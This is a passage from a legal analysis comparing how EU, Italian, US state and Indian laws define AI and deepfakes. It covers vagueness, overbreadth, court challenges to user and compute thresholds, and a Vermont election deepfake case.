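The article is probably clear enough for its central case, a convincing sexual fake of a real person that someone spreads to humiliate her. It is much less clear for political fakes, where the harm may be lost votes that nobody can trace. Italy's constitution requires the legislature to define crimes precisely, and the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar requirement, so a defendant in a political case would have a serious argument that the article is too vague. A court would probably respond by reading "unjust harm" narrowly.

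The harm requirement may also make the Italian offense too narrow. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize publishing sexual deepfakes when this is likely to cause serious harm. Italy requires the harm to have happened, so Picotti thinks the legislature may have to amend the law. A separate offense for sexually explicit fakes, as the directive describes them, would comply with the directive and be clearer.

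### Why guidelines only partly supply precision

The main defense of the AI Act's broad terms is that guidelines can add examples, technical standards can add detail, and the Court of Justice can settle disputes. Under Recital 12, the definition of an AI system should be clear but flexible enough for technology that changes quickly. EU law on legal certainty supports much of this defense, since it allows general terms if a business that takes legal advice can foresee their effect.

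The guidelines help with easy cases, such as a firm that sells an ordinary spreadsheet. But the Commission states in its guidelines on AI systems that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. It also disclaims any "automatic determination or exhaustive lists". According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the guidelines are meant to evolve, so a company may design a product around an example that later changes.

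In practice, regulators will pay attention to the Commission's guidelines. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* describes the draft guidelines on high-risk systems as a strong indication of the Commission's approach, which national authorities are expected to follow. Secure Privacy advises any company that departs from the guidelines to keep a file of its reasons. A company therefore has good reason to follow them, but doing so gives it limited protection.

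The Court of Justice showed the limits of that protection in *Expedia* (2012), a competition case. The Commission had announced in a notice that it would generally not treat agreements between companies with small market shares as significant restrictions of competition. The French authority still fined the travel company Expedia over an agreement that Expedia said fell below the threshold. The Court held that the notice limited the Commission's discretion but did not bind national authorities or courts.

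The same reasoning would make the AI guidelines more reliable for some companies than for others. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. The Commission would find it hard to punish that company for following the Commission's own guidelines. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a bank's credit-scoring system, and a national regulator or judge could decide that paragraph 42 is wrong about logistic regression.

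Technical standards do not settle whether something is an AI system under the Act, because they mainly address how to comply with its duties. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers, such as those on data quality or accuracy. This helps a company that knows its system is high-risk, but not a bank that is unsure whether its formula is an AI system at all. The Court of Justice can settle that question authoritatively, but only after someone brings a suitable case, which may take years.

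Legal certainty would matter more if a member state made an AI Act category part of a crime, as Italy plans to do. On August 4, 2026, the Italian cabinet gave final approval to a decree that would add Article 437-bis to the penal code. According to Rinaldini, it would punish people who design, sell or professionally use high-risk AI without the necessary safety measures or human oversight, if this creates a concrete danger to life or safety. The basic sentence would be one to five years, or two to eight if the danger is to public safety or state security. Gross negligence would also be punishable, with a reduced sentence. The official journal had not published the decree when Rinaldini wrote in September, and it is unclear whether the decree has since taken effect.

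The requirement of a concrete danger excludes mere paperwork failures and most cases like the bank's, but the crime would still depend on Article 6 and its exemptions. For example, Annex III covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, but a provider of software that transcribes those calls for a dispatcher could reasonably regard transcription as a narrow procedural task. If the software gets an address wrong and an ambulance goes to the wrong street, the provider's criminal liability could depend on whether a judge agrees. The Omnibus also postponed the part of the act that contains Article 6. Unless the decree is postponed too, prosecutors would be relying on a classification rule that does not yet apply.

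In a case like this, non-binding guidelines may help the defendant more than the prosecution. If the Commission had published an example treating call transcription as exempt, a court could hardly find that the provider should have foreseen a conviction. An example treating it as high-risk would help the prosecution less, because the Commission cannot create criminal liability that the act and the penal code do not clearly establish.

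## Proportionality review in the EU courts

No EU court appears to have ruled on whether a definition in the AI Act is valid. The best guidance comes from four judgments on three other laws, which cover large online platforms, copyright filters and the screening of air passengers. The courts upheld all three laws, two of them only after the Court of Justice read strict limits into them. These judgments suggest that a court would also uphold the AI Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models, although it might let providers avoid the threshold more easily than the wording implies.

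### How a definition reaches a court

A company can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul an EU measure, but it must sue within about two months. If the measure is legislation, the company must also show that the law concerns it directly and individually. Since *Plaumann* (1963), "individually" has meant that the law singles the company out much as a decision addressed to it would. Being one of only five firms that a rule affects is normally not enough, because a sixth could enter the market.

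The General Court of the European Union's *Order of the General Court (Tenth Chamber) of 21 January 2026* (2026) dismissed Nomad Stays' challenge to new tax rules for short-term rental platforms because the company did not meet this requirement. A second case failed for the same reason, and VATupdate notes that the court therefore did not address the complaints about disproportionate burdens on small operators. An AI developer that had sued over the AI Act in 2024 would probably have failed too, and the time limit for challenging the original act has long passed. National governments do not need to show individual concern, which is why Poland could challenge the EU's copyright directive.

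The second route is through a national court. If a regulator ordered the bank with the logistic regression formula to follow the high-risk rules, the bank could contest the order there. The national judge could then ask the Court of Justice, in a preliminary reference, what "AI system" means or whether the definition is valid. National judges can't declare EU legislation invalid themselves, so a judge who thinks a definition breaches legal certainty has to refer the question.

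A company can also use a plea of illegality. It challenges a European Commission decision against it and argues in the same case that the provision on which the decision is based is invalid. If it wins, the court annuls the decision and does not apply the provision in that case, though the provision formally remains in force.

This is the most realistic route for the developer of a general-purpose model, because the Commission supervises those models directly. Its enforcement powers over them began on August 2, 2026, as Euronews reported that day in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). By mid-October, incidents at AI laboratories had first tested enforcement of the rules, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A developer fined by the Commission could challenge that decision in the EU courts.

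### The first AI Act references

The first questions to the Court of Justice about the AI Act came from a dispute over an unpaid phone bill. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) explains that Yettel, a Bulgarian telecoms company, sued a customer, who argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees was automated decision-making under Article 86. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) sets out the 17 questions that the Sofia District Court sent to the Court of Justice in November 2024, including whether a judge may demand the source code.

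None of the 17 questions in Case C-806/24 concerns the AI Act's validity, and many concern only consumer law. The case is also poorly suited to interpreting the act. Article 86 covers decisions based on the high-risk uses in Annex III, which do not include ordinary phone billing. Billing software that multiplies minutes by a price may not be an AI system, since people wrote all its rules.

The same Bulgarian court sent more questions in the same dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice dismissed them that December as manifestly inadmissible because the Bulgarian court had not given enough information about why it needed the answers (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). It is unclear whether C-806/24 is still open. In May 2026, Smith knew of only one other reference and thought neither could yet succeed on Article 86 (*First EU AI Act cases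 in front of the courts*, 2026).

The other reference, C-245/25, does concern a definition. It also comes from a court in Sofia, in a case involving two Bulgarian insurers, where an expert used software with automated or AI features to help produce a report on which the judge would rely. The court asks whether such software is a "high-risk AI system", according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending. Annex III covers AI intended for use by a judicial authority "or on their behalf" in researching facts and law.

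EU Law Radar suggests that a literal reading excludes the expert's program, but cites the reasoning in *SCHUFA Holding*, where the Court of Justice treated a credit agency's score as a decision because the bank drew heavily on it. A judge may draw just as heavily on an expert's figures. The words "on their behalf" also slightly favor including the program, since a court appoints the expert. The literal reading still seems better, because the word "intended" counts against inclusion. A program sold for insurance calculations does not become a judicial tool when one expert brings it to court.

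The Court of Justice may never decide this question, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 and the Bulgarian judge has asked, citing legal certainty, whether a national court may refer questions about provisions that do not yet apply. *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, by Pliauškaitė, describes a different case as the first generative AI case at the Court. The November 2026 Advocate General's opinion in that case concerns press publishers' rights, not the AI Act.

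### Lenient and strict review

How closely an EU court examines a law depends mainly on which right the law restricts and how severely. For economic regulation that requires political choices and complex assessments, the court asks only whether the measure is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. In the standard example, *Fedesa* (1990), veterinary drug companies challenged a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming, arguing that science had shown the hormones to be safe. The Court of Justice upheld the ban without asking whether it was the best available measure, and accepted that the benefits could justify substantial losses for some businesses.

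The EU courts review a law strictly when it seriously interferes with a fundamental right such as privacy. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice examined a directive that required telecoms companies to keep records, for between six months and two years, of who contacted whom, when and from where. The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime, and set no objective limit on which officials could use the records. The Court held that the legislature had little discretion here and declared the whole directive invalid.

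A law can fall between these two cases by restricting both business freedom and expression. The judges then have to decide which restriction matters more, and that choice often determines the outcome.

### The 45 million users

The closest precedents for a numerical AI threshold concern the Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation on online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can become a "very large online platform" with extra duties to assess and reduce risks.

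Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own goods and lets other merchants sell on its site. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the act. The Commission counted all of the site's users, more than 83 million. Zalando put the number at about 30 million, based on the other merchants' share of sales, which would have kept it below the threshold.

On September 3, 2025, the General Court accepted the Commission's count of Zalando's users because Zalando could not separate those who had seen other merchants' offers from those who had not. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025), this was difficult because some products had one page shared by all sellers, and shoppers learned who was selling only after choosing, for example, a size.

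Zalando also used a plea of illegality, arguing that the threshold violated legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality. The General Court rejected all three arguments. On the risk, it reasoned that a marketplace of that size can help sellers bring dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the population. eucrim reports that the judges read "active user" to include anyone exposed to a third-party seller's content.

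That result is demanding for a company near the user threshold. The act allowed the Commission to lay down a method for counting users, but the Commission had not done so when it designated Zalando, and the choice of method decided the case. Still, sales were a weak substitute for exposure, since most people who look at a jacket do not buy it, and Zalando had designed the pages that made its users hard to separate.

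Amazon lost in the same court on November 19, 2025. The judges rejected objections from the Commission, the Council and a consumer organization that parts of Amazon's case were inadmissible (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2026). Amazon had invoked rights including property, private life, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, according to the headnote of the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2025).

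The General Court accepted that the act restricts Amazon's business freedom, because compliance costs money and requires the company to change how it operates. The Brussels Times' *Amazon may remain subject to additional EU regulations, EU Court rules* reports that the court found the restriction justified by the risks of very large platforms, such as spreading illegal content or undermining consumer protection. *Amazon must follow DSA’s toughest obligations, EU judges rule* (Tar, 2025) reports that this finding covered duties on transparency, data access and recommendation systems. The legislature only had to be able to reasonably connect these harms to platforms of that size, whether or not Amazon had caused any of them.

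Zalando and Amazon both said they would appeal (Law Society Gazette, *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge*; SpaceDaily, *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules*, 2025). It is unclear whether the Court of Justice has decided either appeal. Such appeals cover only questions of law, so the count of 83 million is harder to challenge than the proportionality of the threshold.

### Upload filters and self-learning systems

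*Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) concerned a rule that holds platforms such as YouTube liable for users' copyright violations unless they make "best efforts" to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. Poland argued that this forced platforms to filter uploads automatically and so violated freedom of expression. The Court of Justice agreed that large platforms had no practical alternative to filters, and that filtering before publication restricts expression.

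The Court still upheld the rule because another sentence in the same article says that cooperation between platforms and copyright owners must not block lawful material such as parody and quotation. The Court treated that sentence as requiring a result, whereas the duty to block required only best efforts. Platforms therefore may not use a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads. They also need not block content if they would have to make an independent legal assessment to identify it as unlawful.

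The judgment's weakness is that the Court did not establish whether any filter can recognize a parody. A program can detect that a video contains 20 seconds of a song, but telling whether those seconds mock the song requires interpreting what they mean. If no filter meets the standard, the judgment confines automatic blocking to near-exact copies, and platforms and national courts have to decide what counts as one.

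The Court of Justice went further in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). An EU directive requires airlines to give authorities passenger data, including itineraries and payment details, and allows automated screening for possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive, and the country's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice. The Court reviewed the directive strictly because it affected the privacy of nearly all air passengers.

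The directive allowed officials to compare passengers with "pre-determined criteria". Among other limits, the Court held that this phrase rules out self-learning AI systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It also worried that nobody might be able to explain why an opaque system had flagged a passenger, leaving the passenger with no effective way to contest the result. The error rate supported caution, since human checks in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six automated matches were wrong.

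The phrase "pre-determined" supports this limit well for a system that keeps adjusting itself during use. It supports the limit less clearly for a model that learned its weights from old passenger data and then stopped changing, because that model's criteria were in a sense fixed in advance, even if officials may be unable to state them. The Court's concern about explanations applies to both kinds of system.

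EU judges may not contradict clear wording to keep a law valid. The copyright directive contained a sentence about lawful uploads and the passenger directive contained the word "pre-determined", so in each case the Court had some text on which to base its interpretation.

### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California and New York threshold. The developer must test the model for dangerous behavior, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is the same as for breaking the high-risk rules.

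Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer may submit with the notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects these arguments, the developer can challenge the rejection in the General Court and contest the threshold itself in the same case.

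| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 45 million monthly users in the EU | More than 10^25 training operations |
| What it measures | How many people a service reaches | How much computation went into a model |
| Can the company show that its risk is low? | No | Yes, "exceptionally" |
| Can the Commission designate below the figure? | No | Yes, based on capabilities or impact |
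| Who can change the figure | The Commission, to follow the EU's population | The Commission, to follow technology |

The likely level of review favours the computing threshold. Testing and reporting duties on companies resemble those in *Amazon*, so a court would probably ask only whether the threshold is manifestly inappropriate. The legislature also measured computation for much the same practical reasons as California. The act lets a company avoid its duties by showing that its model is safe, whereas Zalando and Amazon had no such option under the law they failed to overturn. The Commission can also designate a powerful model trained with less computing power, which partly answers the objection that the threshold misses distilled models.

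The comparison with *Zalando* is weaker when it comes to what each threshold measures. The size of a marketplace's audience is directly connected to the harm that worried the judges, because a dangerous toy listed on a larger marketplace can reach more people. Training compute is an input and is much further removed from any harm. The provider of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have the same duties whether the model had 400 users or 400 million.

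The figure also becomes less suitable as training runs grow. Only a few models had crossed it when the legislature adopted the act. If the largest training runs start at 10^25 operations and keep doubling every six months, after four years a model just above the threshold would use less than half a percent of the computation of the largest run. Better algorithms may have made that model as capable as the leading models of four years earlier, but the act's definition compares it with the most advanced models, which it would very likely not match.

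The threshold's age alone would probably not make it invalid, because EU courts normally judge a law by what the legislature could know when it adopted the law, and in 2024 the threshold was a reasonable estimate of the frontier. A developer would have a better chance challenging a recent Commission decision that rejected its arguments, since the court would look at the evidence on the developer's own model.

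The word "exceptionally" becomes the main obstacle there. The drafters closely followed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" based on its user numbers and its turnover or market value. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, tried to rebut that presumption by arguing that it was a challenger to Meta and that its high market value came mostly from its business in China. In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the General Court found these arguments too weak to cast manifest doubt on the presumption. Digital Journal's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Apple lost a challenge under the same law concerning its iOS system and App Store.

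But the Digital Markets Act refers to arguments "manifestly calling into question" its presumption, and the AI Act omits that phrase. A court could reasonably conclude that benchmark results showing a model well behind the frontier are enough to exempt it. As in *Poland*, the court would be using the legislation's text to support a narrower rule, in this case the definition of high-impact capabilities. The counterargument is that exempting dozens of models would no longer be exceptional. The Commission could also argue that a model well behind the leaders can still help someone build a weapon, though the act's definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

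By analogy with *Zalando*, if a developer cannot separate the computing power it used for training from the power it used for discarded experiments, the Commission might count all of it. The analogy isn't exact, because Zalando's users had all at least visited the site, but the judges showed little sympathy for a company whose own records could not support a lower number.

Under the EU treaties, the legislature may let the Commission amend only the "non-essential" elements of a law, so the Commission's power to change the figure is valid only if the figure is non-essential. The better view is that it is, even though it determines who has duties, because the legislature made the essential choice when it defined high-impact capabilities and the figure only helps to identify them. The Commission's discretion is also limited, since Article 51 requires it to adjust the figure when necessary to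 reflect the state of the art, and the Parliament or the Council can block a change.

A change to the threshold would also be easier to challenge than the original figure. An amendment by the Commission is not a legislative act under the EU treaties, so a developer would not have to show individual concern if the amendment affected it directly and required no further implementing measure. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^24 operations, a developer newly above it could probably sue immediately and rely on current evidence about how weak such models are.

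Courts would review the Commission's decisions more strictly if it used the systemic-risk category to control what models may generate. The act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on "society as a whole", which is broad enough that a regulator might use it to demand that chatbots avoid certain lawful political arguments. That would restrict the developer's expression and its users' access to information. A court would then have good reason to limit the phrase to severe harms that can spread widely, as the Court of Justice limited the passenger directive.

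### Narrowing a rule or striking it down

The usual contrast with the United States is that an American court can void an overbroad law, whereas an EU court keeps the law and interprets it more narrowly. The cases on expression partly support this contrast. Park found that Hawaii's deepfake law covered too much satire and barred officials from enforcing it against anyone. The Court of Justice found that upload filters threatened parody, but it left the rule behind them in force, with parody protected.

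Part of the difference is that Park, as a federal judge, had no authority to rewrite a Hawaii statute, while the Court of Justice is the final interpreter of EU law. The U.S. Supreme Court has similar authority over federal statutes, and in *Hansen* it took much the same approach as the Court of Justice in *Poland*, reading "encourage or induce" narrowly enough to save the clause. A fair comparison would therefore be between the AI Act and a federal AI statute.

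EU courts also strike laws down. The Court of Justice did so in *Digital Rights Ireland* and again in 2022, when it invalidated a provision that opened registers of companies' real owners to the general public, because the provision interfered too much with the owners' privacy. In both cases the excessive reach was central to the law, so a narrower reading could not have removed it. The Court can be as unwilling as an American judge to sever part of a provision. Poland had first asked it to annul only the clauses on filtering, but the Court refused to consider that request separately because the rest of the article would not have made sense without them.

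When an EU court annuls a law, the effect can be wider than in many American cases. Annulment removes EU legislation for everyone, whereas Mendez's order against AB 2839 protected only three plaintiffs. After the Court of Justice declares a law invalid on a reference from one national court, other national courts can also treat it as invalid.

The drawback of saving a law by interpretation instead of striking it down is that the published text stays the same. An official who reads the passenger directive will find no mention of machine learning, and a user whose parody disappears may not know that the Court has forbidden the filter that removed it. People who keep quiet out of caution benefit from the Court's interpretation only if they hear about it.

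EU and American courts reach much the same result on economic rules. The EU's "manifestly inappropriate" test resembles the American rational basis test, under which Massachusetts could force a healthy police officer to retire at 50. A computing threshold would probably pass both tests.

Timing is a bigger practical difference. Kohls won a preliminary injunction against AB 2839 two weeks after he sued, while Amazon's case took more than two years. In September 2023, Amazon persuaded the president of the General Court to suspend one of its duties, publishing a searchable archive of its advertisements. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that order six months later, so Amazon had to comply while its case continued.

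## Drafting strategies compared

AI laws in the United States and Europe use about nine drafting techniques to set their scope, often several in one statute. Techniques that make a law clearer often make it go out of date sooner, and some that keep a law current also make it too broad.

### Whether to define AI at all

Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argued in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020) that there may be no right legal definition of robots or AI, because the technology is too varied and changes too fast. For example, they thought the definition in a California law on undisclosed bots was broad enough to cover an ordinary person with a smartphone. Their main advice is to regulate conduct rather than things ("verbs, not nouns"). Where a law has to tell machines from people, they would let courts decide case by case. If a fixed definition is unavoidable, they would have a regulator write it and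 expect to replace it soon.

The advice to focus on conduct fits the American cases fairly well. The state laws on sharing intimate images survived without defining AI because they described an act, a victim and a lack of consent. But a law can describe conduct as vaguely as it defines technology. Hawaii's Act 191 failed largely because nobody could tell when a post risked "changing the voting behavior" of the electorate.

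Casey and Lemley's case-by-case approach is harder to reconcile with the vagueness rule, since people would learn what the law covered only after they had acted. That may be acceptable when two companies argue about who pays for an accident, but not in a criminal law on political videos.

In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed that a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. He found that existing definitions of AI failed the most important of these requirements, so he advised lawmakers to name the sources of risk instead of relying on the term "AI". Those sources could be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as acting on the physical world.

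Schuett's requirements closely match the legal tests, with excess coverage corresponding to overbreadth and imprecision to vagueness. The requirements also conflict, because definitions often gain flexibility by leaving something open, which makes them less precise. A definition that names a technical approach is precise, for example, but it depends on developers continuing to use that approach.

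In 2022 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson defended a broad definition of AI in *Wired*, arguing that the EU should not narrow its draft definition to machine learning because simple software can harm people too. The bank's credit formula, which uses a decades-old statistical method, supports her view. Her argument works best where the rest of the law is narrow, as with the EU's list of high-risk uses.

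In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett and several colleagues later suggested starting with broad principles for frontier developers, under close supervision, and probably moving to more specific rules as regulators learn. The first companies covered would have the least notice of what the law requires. That seems tolerable for a few large developers that talk to their regulator regularly, but much less so for the general public.

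The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared two ways of drafting laws in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act, while courts supply much of the content of a standard, such as "drive reasonably", afterward. Rules take more work to write, so they are most worthwhile when many people often face the same question. By that reasoning, deepfake laws need precise rules, since anyone with a phone can post a video and few people will ask a lawyer first, while frontier developers could manage with a standard. California did nearly the opposite. AB 2839 subjected satirists to the standard "reasonably likely to harm", while SB 53 set a numerical threshold for the largest AI companies.

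### The techniques and their results

| Technique | Vagueness | Overbreadth | Changing technology | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of uses | Low, except at the edges of each item | Depends on the items | New uses need an amendment | No ruling on the lists in the EU AI Act or Colorado's law |
| Numerical threshold | Very low, apart from how to count | Can cover harmless models or firms | Ages fast | EU General Court upheld the 45 million user line; no known challenge to 10^26 |
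| Technique, such as "machine learning" | Low for named methods, higher for catch-all terms | Does not separate satire from fraud | Ages fast without a catch-all | Hawaii's list, ending in "digital technology", fell with Act 191 |
| Effect, such as "likely to harm" | High when the effect is on voters | High | Ages well | Void for vagueness in California and Hawaii |
| Reasonable-viewer test | Moderate | Still covers convincing satire | Adapts, but depends on what viewers believe | Not the ground of the vagueness ruling on AB 2839; kept Kohls outside Minnesota's law |
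| Intent or actual harm | Reduces it if the object is definite | Reduces it if the purpose is not ordinary advocacy | Ages well | Helped in *Williams* and *VanBuren*; untested in Minnesota's election law |
| Satire exemption | Adds a disputed term | Reduces it | Ages well | A Vermont satirist won an injunction, but only after an investigation |
| Disclaimer | Low if the format is fixed | Replaces a ban with compelled speech | Formats age | California's label failed; Montana cannot enforce its rule against two plaintiffs |
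| Delegation to a regulator | Reduces it once rules exist | Rules can narrow the law or widen it | Adapts fastest | Colorado has drafted rules; EU guidelines do not bind courts |

The table doesn't show how much the drafting techniques affect each other. In Hawaii's Act 191, for example, the list of technologies began with generative adversarial networks, the method behind many early deepfakes. By the time Hawaii enacted the law in 2024, most leading image generators used diffusion instead, so a list limited to the older method would not have covered them. The act also listed "artificial intelligence" and "digital technology", which covered the newer generators but made the precise part of the list unnecessary. Drafters who fear that a list will become outdated often end it with a catch-all, which then determines what the law covers.

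A computing threshold has no catch-all, so it goes out of date as training runs grow, and a developer may be able to stay below it by distilling a larger model.

The reasonable-viewer test remains applicable longer because it does not refer to any technology. The same words can cover a crude face swap that fooled people in 2018 and a flawless video today. But the test depends on what viewers are willing to believe. If people learn to distrust any surprising clip of a politician, a defendant could argue that no reasonable person would take such a clip as authentic without checking. The law would then cover less as fakes became more common, contrary to its purpose.

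A law can describe technology loosely if its other requirements are precise. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act covers forgeries made by software, AI or "other technological means", a phrase about as open as Hawaii's. The phrase causes few problems there because, for the criminal offense, the forgery must also show specified body parts of an identifiable person and be published without consent. Hawaii's law was loose about the technology, the audience and the harm.

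Defining those other elements precisely helps only if they are also narrow. Minnesota's list of intimate parts is fairly clear, but it includes the inner thigh. Intent to influence an election is also a clear requirement, but almost every campaigner has that intent.

Delegation lets a legislature leave a definition for an official to write later. This suits economic rules such as Colorado's new law, where the attorney general can define what it means to "materially influence" a decision before the law's duties take effect. In speech laws, delegation may let an official who belongs to a political party decide which political videos are unlawful, and speakers have no guidance until the official acts.

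### Vermont's bill before and after the California ruling

Vermont senators introduced S.23 in January 2025, after a similar law had failed in California. Reason Foundation's *Vermont attempts to regulate political AI deepfakes* describes the bill as closely mirroring that law, AB 2839, though S.23 required a disclosure instead of banning deepfakes and did not require a label on satire.

Legislators knew of the legal risk early. Coleman (2025), testifying for the free speech group FIRE, told them about the first injunction against California's law. He added that deepfakes had apparently played no meaningful role in any election cycle since 2020, which he thought showed that milder measures were enough. In April, Schilling (2025), testifying for the ACLU of Vermont, raised further concerns about speech on candidates and elections.

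The successive texts are in Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2025), and the main changes were these:

| Element | As introduced, January 2025 | House version, June 2025 | Final act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Seems to show an individual saying or doing something that did not occur, or leaves a fundamentally different impression | "Authentic representation" of a candidate | "Realistic representation" of a candidate or other individual |
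| Link to the election | Intent to injure a candidate's reputation, influence the outcome or deceive a voter | Injures the candidate's reputation or attempts to unduly influence the outcome | Injures a candidate's reputation, or attempts to unduly influence the outcome with materially false information |
| Knowledge that the item is covered | Knows or should have known | Knows | Knows |
| Size of the label | At least as large as the largest other text | Easily readable | Easily readable |

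The House made two of the best changes before the final California ruling of August 2025. It removed the phrase "should have known", which could have penalized an honest mistake, and the rule on letter size that made California's parody label so intrusive.

The Senate committee returned to the bill in January 2026, with the *Kohls v. Bonta* opinion among its papers. According to Citizen Portal's *Senate committee tweaks S.23 on synthetic election media* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting, the committee's lawyer said that such laws must use the least restrictive means. He suggested covering only demonstrably false statements of fact, or limiting lawsuits to candidates who could show concrete harm. The bill's House sponsor also asked for specific wording because a presidential order had created a task force to review state AI laws.

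The final text adopts part of this advice. An attempt to influence the outcome now counts only if it provides "materially false information to voters", which is easier to check than whether it affects a candidate's chances. This part also broadens the law by covering fakes of any individual, such as an election official.

The part about candidates in Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026), now Act 75, is weaker because it does not expressly require the portrayal to be false. It covers an image or recording that someone has intentionally manipulated with "digital technology", if it looks realistic and injures the candidate's reputation. Read literally, that includes a genuine clip of a candidate's gaffe that an opponent has brightened and cropped. The opponent would then have to add a label stating that the clip "depicts speech or conduct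 that did not occur", which would be untrue. One more word in the definition would have made clear that the legislature meant only false portrayals. Without it, a court could still infer this from the label's wording.

"Injures" also creates a problem of timing, because it refers to an actual injury, and a person has to decide whether to label the video before anyone has seen it. The reference to an actual injury does make the word sound more definite than California's "reasonably likely to harm". The requirement that the person "knows" the item is covered should protect someone who did not expect an injury, but it is unclear how anyone could know of one in advance.

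Governor Phil Scott signed the bill on March 5, 2026, and it took effect immediately. The first dispute was over a 49-second AI video that Hank Poitras, who posts online as Planet Hank, published on June 7. In it, a Republican candidate, Mark Coester, scoops up Representative Becca Balint with an excavator and drops her into a dumpster. Five days later, Attorney General Charity Clark's office sent Poitras a letter demanding to know which AI tools and prompts he had used and whether he had meant the video to look realistic, the Vermont newspaper Seven Days reported. The office warned of possible criminal prosecution, as the act requires in such notices, but indicated that it would probably drop the matter if he added the label.

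Poitras sued the Vermont attorney general, arguing that the video was obviously satire and that the law was overbroad. He said the law gave little detail about what counts as reputational harm and might reach truthful but unflattering statements. Balint had criticized the video as deception, while Coester called it "hilarious", according to News From The States' *Content creator Planet Hank sues Vermont attorney general over AI video probe*.

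In September, federal judge William Sessions barred Clark from investigating Poitras over the video. *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate* (Charles, 2026) quotes Sessions on the video's "ridiculous nature", including the voiceover and the unnatural look of the people in it. Those remarks are only about the video, and it is unclear whether he also ruled on Act 75's definitions. The act appears to remain in force for everyone else.

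The satire exemption did not adequately protect Poitras. The act does not define satire or parody, and it lets the attorney general open an investigation whenever there is "reason to believe" someone has violated it. Poitras had to hire a lawyer, and he got his injunction after the August primary for which he had made the video.

### Disclosure instead of a ban

Vermont's legislators told Seven Days that they chose a disclosure rule over a ban because of free speech. Stewart and Littau count 20 states with laws against false images or recordings of candidates in *The Right to Lie with AI?* (2026), and mandatory disclaimers are among the common provisions they review. A disclosure rule can differ little from a ban. Hawaii's law was a ban with a safe harbor for labeled media, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reasonably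 describes it as a disclaimer requirement.

Montana's experience suggests that requiring disclosure will not by itself protect a law in court. The state's statute requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The political committee Accountability in State Government and its coordinator, former legislator Dan Bartel, challenged it. On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters barred state officials from enforcing the law against them, allowing them to run their planned advertisements before the general election. According to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026), she found their fear of enforcement legitimate because of complaints during the primary and the state campaign regulator's response.

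*Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (Manney, 2026) reports that the judge was concerned about viewpoint discrimination. Such a law requires a label on a fake that makes a candidate look corrupt but not on one that makes the same candidate look heroic. The candidate part of Vermont's act has the same weakness, since it applies only to media that injure a reputation. Vermont's senators had asked whether their bill would cover artificially positive statements.

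A legislature could avoid the viewpoint problem by requiring a modest label on every realistic synthetic depiction of a candidate, flattering or not. The rule would also be clearer, because nobody would have to judge harm. But it would worsen the overbreadth problem by covering far more speech, including harmless fakes, and strict scrutiny would probably still apply because the rule would single out political subjects.

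### India's two definitions

India's government made a similar choice in its October 2025 draft rules for online platforms, which broadly defined "synthetically generated information" as information that someone creates or alters with a computer so that it reasonably appears authentic or true. A photograph sharpened by a phone could meet that test.

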